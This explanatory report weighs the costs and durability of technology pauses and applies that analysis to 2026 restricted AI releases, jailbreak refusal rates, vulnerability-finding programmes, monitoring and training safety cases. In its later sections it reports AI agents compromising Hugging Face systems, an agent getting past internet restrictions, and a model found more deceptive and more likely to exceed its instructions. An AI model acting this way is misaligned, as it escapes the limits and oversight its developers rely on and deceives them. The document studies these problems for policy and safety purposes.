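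According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, when rivals' capabilities are revealed, states compete less if they discover they are far apart but may compete harder if they discover they are close. Inspectors who confirm that a rival has stopped therefore help sustain a delay more than spies who report how close the rival is.

### How a pause can do harm

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He presents them as plausible but gives no evidence of how likely they are. Some could result from any long wait, such as a recession or longer exposure to dangers that better technology would have reduced. Most of the others involve displacement, an overhang, lost credibility or a pause that never ends, and these problems could also arise from pausing other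 technologies.

#### Displacement

Work may continue despite a delay or ban, whether in secret, in less cooperative countries or among less careful developers. An exemption for national security could move it into military laboratories, which have less outside scrutiny and more interest in destructive uses. Even a failed campaign for a ban or delay might speed up a race by advertising the technology's importance.

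There is good evidence that displacement happens. In 1996 the US Congress barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. Private funders continued to support work on embryonic stem cells, and some American states began paying for it to keep researchers from moving abroad. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which has no inspectors, and then ran a large secret programme. The chemical weapons treaty does have inspectors, and Sandberg considers its enforcement fairly effective, although some states have still used the weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a biological laboratory is easier to hide than a chemical factory.

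Covering military as well as civilian work and detecting cheating quickly can help a delay or ban hold. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) gives a reason for this.

In one model, firms that face a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't monitor one another well, each holds out in the hope that the others will stop first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds that cheating becomes more attractive when a firm can hide its progress for longer, since it can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. For example, if a firm gains 10 units for each month of secret progress and loses 60 when the agreement collapses, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than six months. Monthly inspections would therefore remove the temptation that annual ones would leave in place.

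#### Overhang

A pause in AI development could end in a sudden jump in capability if hardware and algorithms kept improving, and people would have missed the chance to adapt to weaker systems first. If available computing power doubled every two years, for example, developers could use four times as much to build a system after a four-year pause.

Regulators could include the improving components in the pause, but this would require much wider controls. A simpler remedy is to restart in stages. If the rules let developers double their computing power every six months, they would take a year to use up the fourfold increase, and regulators could stop them if a problem appeared.

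Bostrom offers no historical case of a dangerous overhang, and the nearest examples are weak evidence. Psychedelic research has recovered after decades of restriction without an obvious jump in danger, but it depends much less on computing power. The concern is reasonable when a technology's components improve quickly and minor when they hardly change.

#### Lost credibility

A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one when they need it. The same can happen if campaigners predict a disaster that doesn't occur. Badly designed rules may use up time on paperwork without reducing the danger. A campaign can also radicalise some of its supporters, or lead companies to defend each other and play down the risks.

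In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, then stopped after reports that some of them had developed a rare nerve disorder. This false alarm embarrassed health officials, but false alarms don't always ruin a profession's reputation. The scientists at Asilomar overestimated the danger of recombinant DNA, yet governments and other scientists still took biologists seriously when they later warned about mirror life.

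Advocates can protect their credibility by stating what they expect to learn during a pause and what result would end it. They should also describe the danger as a probability. If they give a 10% chance of disaster, they expect none nine times out of ten, but the public may remember only the warning. Bostrom would also pause late, when the system is nearly finished and safety researchers have more to test.

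#### A pause that never ends

People may keep postponing the end of a pause. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has decided to enter cold water but keeps waiting another minute. Even without procrastination, the people in charge at any given time may be healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades, and by then others with the same preference will have replaced them.

A conditional pause can last for half a century, as California's nuclear law has. Interest groups can also prolong a ban. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it. In both cases, some people benefited from the restriction or had little reason to end it.

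An expiry date ends a pause by default, so supporters have to argue for each renewal. But the pause could then lapse before the safeguard is ready merely because legislators can't agree. A compromise is to require a vote by a fixed date but keep the pause in force for a short, specified period if the vote fails.

Competition usually keeps a delay from lasting forever, because somebody eventually refuses to wait. Bostrom is therefore most concerned about pauses under one dominant actor or a tightly enforced international regime, which might also become oppressive. But a single point of enforcement also helps a ban hold. Limits on an authority's power to extend a pause therefore become more important the more reliably it can maintain one.

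He is more favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up some of its lead. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) defines catch-up time as the number of months a leader could halt, starting now, and stay ahead. A leader with a catch-up time of four months can't wait alone for a safeguard that takes two years. It would need an agreement with its rivals for the other twenty months.

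### Judging whether a delay will last

The number of actors and the length of the wait both matter. Suppose that each of $n$ actors has an independent chance $b$ of breaking a delay in any year. The chance that nobody breaks it for $T$ years is

$$(1-b)^{nT}$$

If five actors each have an independent 5% chance per year of breaking a delay, a one-year delay has a 77% chance of holding and a four-year delay has a 36% chance. With only two actors, the four-year delay has a 66% chance. Finishing the safeguard sooner may therefore improve a delay's chance of holding more than stricter enforcement would.

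Anyone assessing a proposed delay can work through this checklist:

- **Date.** When will the safeguard be working wherever the hazard is? Use a cautious estimate, because the delay has to outlast a late safeguard too.
- **Actors.** Who could deploy the technology before then? Include armed forces, private groups and countries outside the agreement.
- **Temptation.** What would each of them gain by going first, and what do they lose by waiting? Give particular attention to a capable rival that is falling behind.
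- **Detection.** Could inspectors discover a breach before the cheat had gained much from it?
- **Control.** Does the technology depend on a material, supplier or payment system that a few organisations can restrict?
- **Breach.** Would one violation cause a disaster, or only some extra harm? Would the other actors then abandon the delay?
- **Safeguard work.** Can the people building the safeguard continue, and do they have the money and a reason to finish?
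- **Restart.** Who decides when to end the delay, on what evidence and by what date? Can use resume in stages?

A two-year delay in selling unscreened DNA printers does fairly well on this list, if developers can finish the screening in that time. Regulators can watch the manufacturers if there are only a few, and laboratories can order DNA by post while they wait. One unscreened machine would be dangerous but would not make a disaster certain. The delay would probably fail if anyone could build the printer from cheap parts and a design on the internet. Regulators would then do better to control the chemicals it uses, if few companies supply them, and to put more effort into detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines.

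## Applying the procedure to AI model releases in 2026

In 2026 two companies built AI models that could find unknown flaws in well-protected software and write working attacks on them. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and let only selected organisations use it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group. The steps for a DNA printer also apply to these models: classify the technology, choose the safeguard, work out how long to wait, allow limited use, and judge whether the delay can last.

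### Class and safeguard

A model like Astra is a general-purpose technology, so it makes sense to sort its uses separately. Most customers want help with writing, research or ordinary programming, which are near-pure benefits because they do a lot of good and carry little hazard. Another possible use, breaking into other people's systems without permission, is a near-pure hazard.

Advanced security work is the difficult case because defenders and attackers both need to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it, and their requests to the model may look the same. This use belongs in the safeguard-first class because it could make software much safer if developers could keep attackers from using it.

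A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it if something goes wrong, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, run and alter. Even when a company can withdraw a model, doing so doesn't repair the damage from past attacks.

One kind of safeguard is safety technology, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests. Another is to repair the world's software before attackers get a model of similar ability. In May, Anthropic stated that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic therefore planned to delay general release until stronger safeguards existed, and to use the time to repair software.

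OpenAI relied more on safety technology. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, refused 59%. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement. But an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 59% of the time:

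$$1-0.915^{10}\approx 59\%$$

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards besides refusals, including stricter limits for suspicious accounts and software that detects misuse. But the calculation shows why refusals alone would not be enough.

### Two restricted releases

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, classifies a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

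On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. This was a precautionary default, because OpenAI acted without waiting for proof that Astra was above the threshold.

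Evidence of Astra's ability to attack software came within weeks. The model got a perfect score on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, during which Astra also found two unknown ones. In separate expert assessments, it developed working attacks using unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release.

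The public would get Astra with the safeguards switched on. A small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions first, then defenders in an access programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Start of restricted access | April 2026 | September 2026 |
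| General public | No access at first | Access with cyber safeguards |
| Advanced cyber work | About 50 organisations, and more from June | A small group of testers, then Daybreak Blue |
| Main protection | Choice of users | Refusals, misuse detection and monitoring, with a choice of users for advanced work |

Anthropic's approach is safer if the restrictions inside a model are easy to defeat, because a criminal without an account can't try to jailbreak it. But it also withholds the harmless uses. OpenAI's approach comes closer to sorting a technology by use, and it is better if the safeguards can separate harmful uses from harmless ones.

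Both companies widened access in stages. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that Anthropic was expanding the programme beyond its first partners by June. These stages resemble an adaptive speed limit, except that the companies set their own caps. They also left the conditions for the next stage vague. It is reasonable to wait for "stronger safeguards", but an outsider can't tell when a company has met that condition. OpenAI published Astra's refusal rate without stating what rate would have been too low.

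### What defenders did with their lead

The partners in Anthropic's access programme, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*. In about a month, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, by Anthropic's count.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Claude Mythos and fixed them. That was more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found about 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

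Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The table gives its figures for late May.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | About 1,590 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

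The checks support the claim that the model finds real flaws, although reviewers agreed that the flaw was serious in only 62% of cases. Serious flaws took about two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

The gap between findings and fixes then widened. Anthropic publishes a ledger of its findings, which the security company VulnCheck has followed. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes in early September. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported 37,966 findings and 217 fixes by 9 November. Over that period, the ledger gained about 190 findings a day and one fix every four days.

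*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presents the 217 fixes as the result of the whole project, but Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws. That count must leave out at least some of the partners' repairs to their own software.

Dividing fixes by all findings is also unfair to the maintainers, who can't repair a flaw that nobody has reported to them. In September the ledger listed another 2,096 findings as disclosed to maintainers. Maintainers had fixed roughly 9% of the findings reported to them, compared with 0.8% of all findings, though 9% is still low after five months.

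Some reports also wasted maintainers' time. VulnCheck counts 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, did not accept 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities.

Companies seem to be better at fixing flaws in their own code than open-source projects are. Anthropic also sells a scanning service that uses a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, and proposes repairs. Its customers patched 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. The comparison with open-source projects is rough because these flaws may have been easier to fix, but it suggests that paid staff and proposed repairs matter more than having the most powerful model.

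None of these counts measures how many attacks the project prevented. Of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, VulnCheck knows of only two that attackers have exploited. The repairs may have come in time, or attackers may have had easier targets. Nobody has a comparison group of similar software that Mythos Preview did not scan.

Patching a flaw can also increase the danger for a while. Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, told TechTarget that a new patch gives attackers a blueprint of the flaw. Everyone who has not installed the patch is then easier to attack. A patch, like a lock on a nuclear weapon, therefore counts as a safeguard only once people are using it.

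### How long the lead lasts

Defenders keep their lead until attackers can get a similar model without safeguards. The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough estimate of how long that lead lasts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the lag at about four months overall. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, puts it at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

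An open-weight model with cyber skills similar to Mythos Preview's would be due between early August and early November 2026, counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview. VulnCheck made its November count at the end of that period. For Astra, the same calculation gives early January to early April 2027.

These dates could be too early or too late. The gap is based on earlier models, and an unusually large advance may take longer to copy. An open model that matches a closed one on a test may also do worse against a real target. But criminals could end the lead early by stealing a closed model or getting around its restrictions.

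A calculation like Mosca's inequality shows whether such a lead is long enough. Suppose checking and reporting a flaw takes two months, writing the patch takes half a month, and users need three months to install it, for a total of 5.5 months. With a seven-month lead, flaws the model finds in the first six weeks can be fixed everywhere before attackers catch up. If the lead is only four months, even a flaw found on the first day remains open for six weeks after attackers catch up.

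Defenders can shorten several of these steps. Automatic updates speed up installation, and funding maintainers speeds up checking and patching. Extending the lead by a month would achieve little if maintainers fixed only another seven or eight flaws in that time, as the recent pace of fixes in the ledger suggests. Anthropic has worked with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers handle the reports.

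The estimated lead is also much shorter than the 1.3-year pause that is often optimal in Bostrom's model once a capability exists, so one company can't protect the world for that long by restricting its own AI model.

### Gates before training

Restrictions on release apply to a finished model, but several incidents in 2026 happened before that stage. In July, OpenAI agents (models that act through software tools) compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Astra was not involved. According to Fortune (2026), an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named played a key role.

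The same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described problems with another model, which the company had trained for long tasks. Employees using it saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused their access, added new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited use. In September an agent got past the company's internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

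A safeguard check at public release would have stopped none of this. Like the mousepox experiment, some AI work needs safeguards in place before it starts.

OpenAI drew much the same conclusion. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) for the company's latest models intended for deployment. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

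Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. Staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A dangerous action could therefore continue for about an hour even if everything goes as planned, so the agent must also be unable to reach anything important. By November the company considered it responsible to train frontier models only without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

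#### Safety cases for training

In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more formal requirement, that developers produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use them. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal it has not yet reached, because each new level of AI capability can bring unpredicted behaviour.

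Under the proposal, the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto a run. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team writes a report arguing against the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. A run pauses automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time. After a serious incident, the company would publish what it found.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue for starting this early in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They criticise AI safety cases that cover only deployment or give little attention to development. In other industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in tests is only part of the evidence. A developer who reports only that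 it found no dangerous behaviour in a finished model offers much less evidence of safety than an aircraft manufacturer does.

OpenAI's proposal answers part of this criticism, but its guidelines cover reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting a safety case by stage, because decisions in training affect what can go wrong in use. In November OpenAI described safety reviews that cover more of a model's life, held before it moves from research to internal use and again before it goes to customers. The reviews would come closer to a conventional safety case if each one had to update the same argument.

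The document can also become a formality, which safety engineers call paper safety. A company can reduce this danger by showing that its reviews sometimes stop a release. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will act on a bad result, but weaker evidence that it would do so under pressure, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and OpenAI could keep selling it.

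Outside assessors could provide a stronger check. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo plans to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months and to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access.

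David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, doubts that more rules will be enough. He left the company and argued in October that AI firms are not nearly careful enough, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He wants them to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, where backup systems catch human mistakes. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

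### Calls to slow down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known case for slowing down in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. He wanted developers to spend the time gained on safety research. A letter from AI company employees also supported slowing down. The incidents of 2026 strengthen this case because they occurred at companies that already had safety policies and staff to carry them out.

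President Trump rejected the idea and promised never to stifle AI. His administration relied on a voluntary accord with leading companies about internal controls and outside auditors. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested the industry did not need a general slowdown, and noted that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

Zuckerberg's example and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra both support letting companies decide case by case. A general slowdown would also delay models that help defenders, such as the one Mozilla used. But competition gives every company a reason to set a lower standard than it would like.

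Anthropic's rules show the effect of competition. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes earlier company policies that set conditions for halting development when safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause regardless of what competitors did. Under version 3.0, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over them.

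One reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may just let less careful ones overtake it. The old pledge might also have collapsed the first time it became hard to keep. But the new policy gives the least protection when several companies are level and each can point to the others as its reason for continuing. The race models suggest that reducing hostility between rivals would help more than promises each company makes alone.

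OpenAI still has a broader promise in place, made in a September policy statement, to slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. Its summer pauses give that promise some credibility, but they lasted weeks, and nobody has yet seen a leading developer wait for a safeguard while a rival took its customers.

Some proposals would make a delay last longer. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* suggests that Anthropic quietly hold back its next top model until a competitor catches up. This would use up Anthropic's lead without requiring a formal agreement between companies, since such an agreement might raise problems under competition law. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt development of ChatGPT until third parties approve its safeguards. That would put the decision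 to resume outside OpenAI's control, but it would bind only OpenAI.

### What more time would buy

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how much safer AI might become if safety research had more time or computing power. In the starting case, a company uses 50% of its computing power to make its models more capable, 5% to make them safer, and 45% to serve customers, and it takes 18 months to go from an AI that automates programming to one that outperforms top experts.

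The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its probability per month, if it has not happened yet, is

$$\lambda=\left(h+k\dot F\right)e^{-S}$$

Here $h$ is the state risk at the current level of capability, $k$ is the step risk per unit of capability gained, and $\dot F$ is the speed of progress. The stock of safety knowledge, $S$, reduces both risks. With the ordinary 5% share, a month of safety research lowers all later risk by about 8%.

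More computing power speeds up this learning, but with diminishing returns. If $s$ is the share for safety research, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to

$$\frac12+\frac12\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}$$

Raising the share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Half of the learning in the starting case comes from studying models already in use, which needs no dedicated computing power.

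Gan takes the starting risk of catastrophe, 75% without a slowdown, from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also tries 25%. The table compares pauses at the start of the 18 months with a policy that gives safety research more computing power without causing delay. The rows for four and seven months apply the paper's assumptions to the estimated lead over open-weight models on cyber tasks.

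| Policy | Risk if it starts at 75% | Risk if it starts at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Four-month pause | 63% | 19% |
| Seven-month pause | 54% | 15% |
| Twelve-month pause | 40% | 10% |
| More safety computing, no pause | 51% | 14% |

The extra computing power achieves slightly more than a seven-month pause would. The company takes it from customers, who lose the equivalent of about two months of normal service. The company uses more of it early because early knowledge reduces more of the later risk. If the company could also cut capability research, the result would improve by less than one percentage point at this budget.

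Gan assumes the figures for the twelve-month pause in order to set the value of safety research, so they can't also be evidence that a pause works. If safety research were half as productive, a seven-month pause would reduce the 75% risk only to about 65%. Gan also assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date, which may be optimistic because each new AI model can behave in ways that earlier ones did not. Gan's model covers loss of control but does not estimate the harm from criminals using AI.

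Slowing capability research gains less time than one might expect. If the company halves that share from 50% to 25%, it finishes only 4.1 months later. The delay is short because progress falls by less than half, due to diminishing returns, and because the total supply of computing power keeps growing.

Whether customers or capability research should give up the computing power depends on what would happen after the 18 months. If the company could then use its freed research computers to serve customers, any delay would hurt those customers a lot, so taking the computing power from them earlier would be a smaller loss. If it could not, capability research should contribute too. Gan also finds that taking from capability research is the smaller loss when research uses more than about 64% of the total. In one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of spending on computing went to uses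 other than serving paying customers, which favours taking from research.

Under the same assumptions, two weeks of ordinary safety research would lower later risk by only about 4%. OpenAI's summer pause may have lowered it more, because staff spent the time fixing weaknesses that an incident had just revealed.
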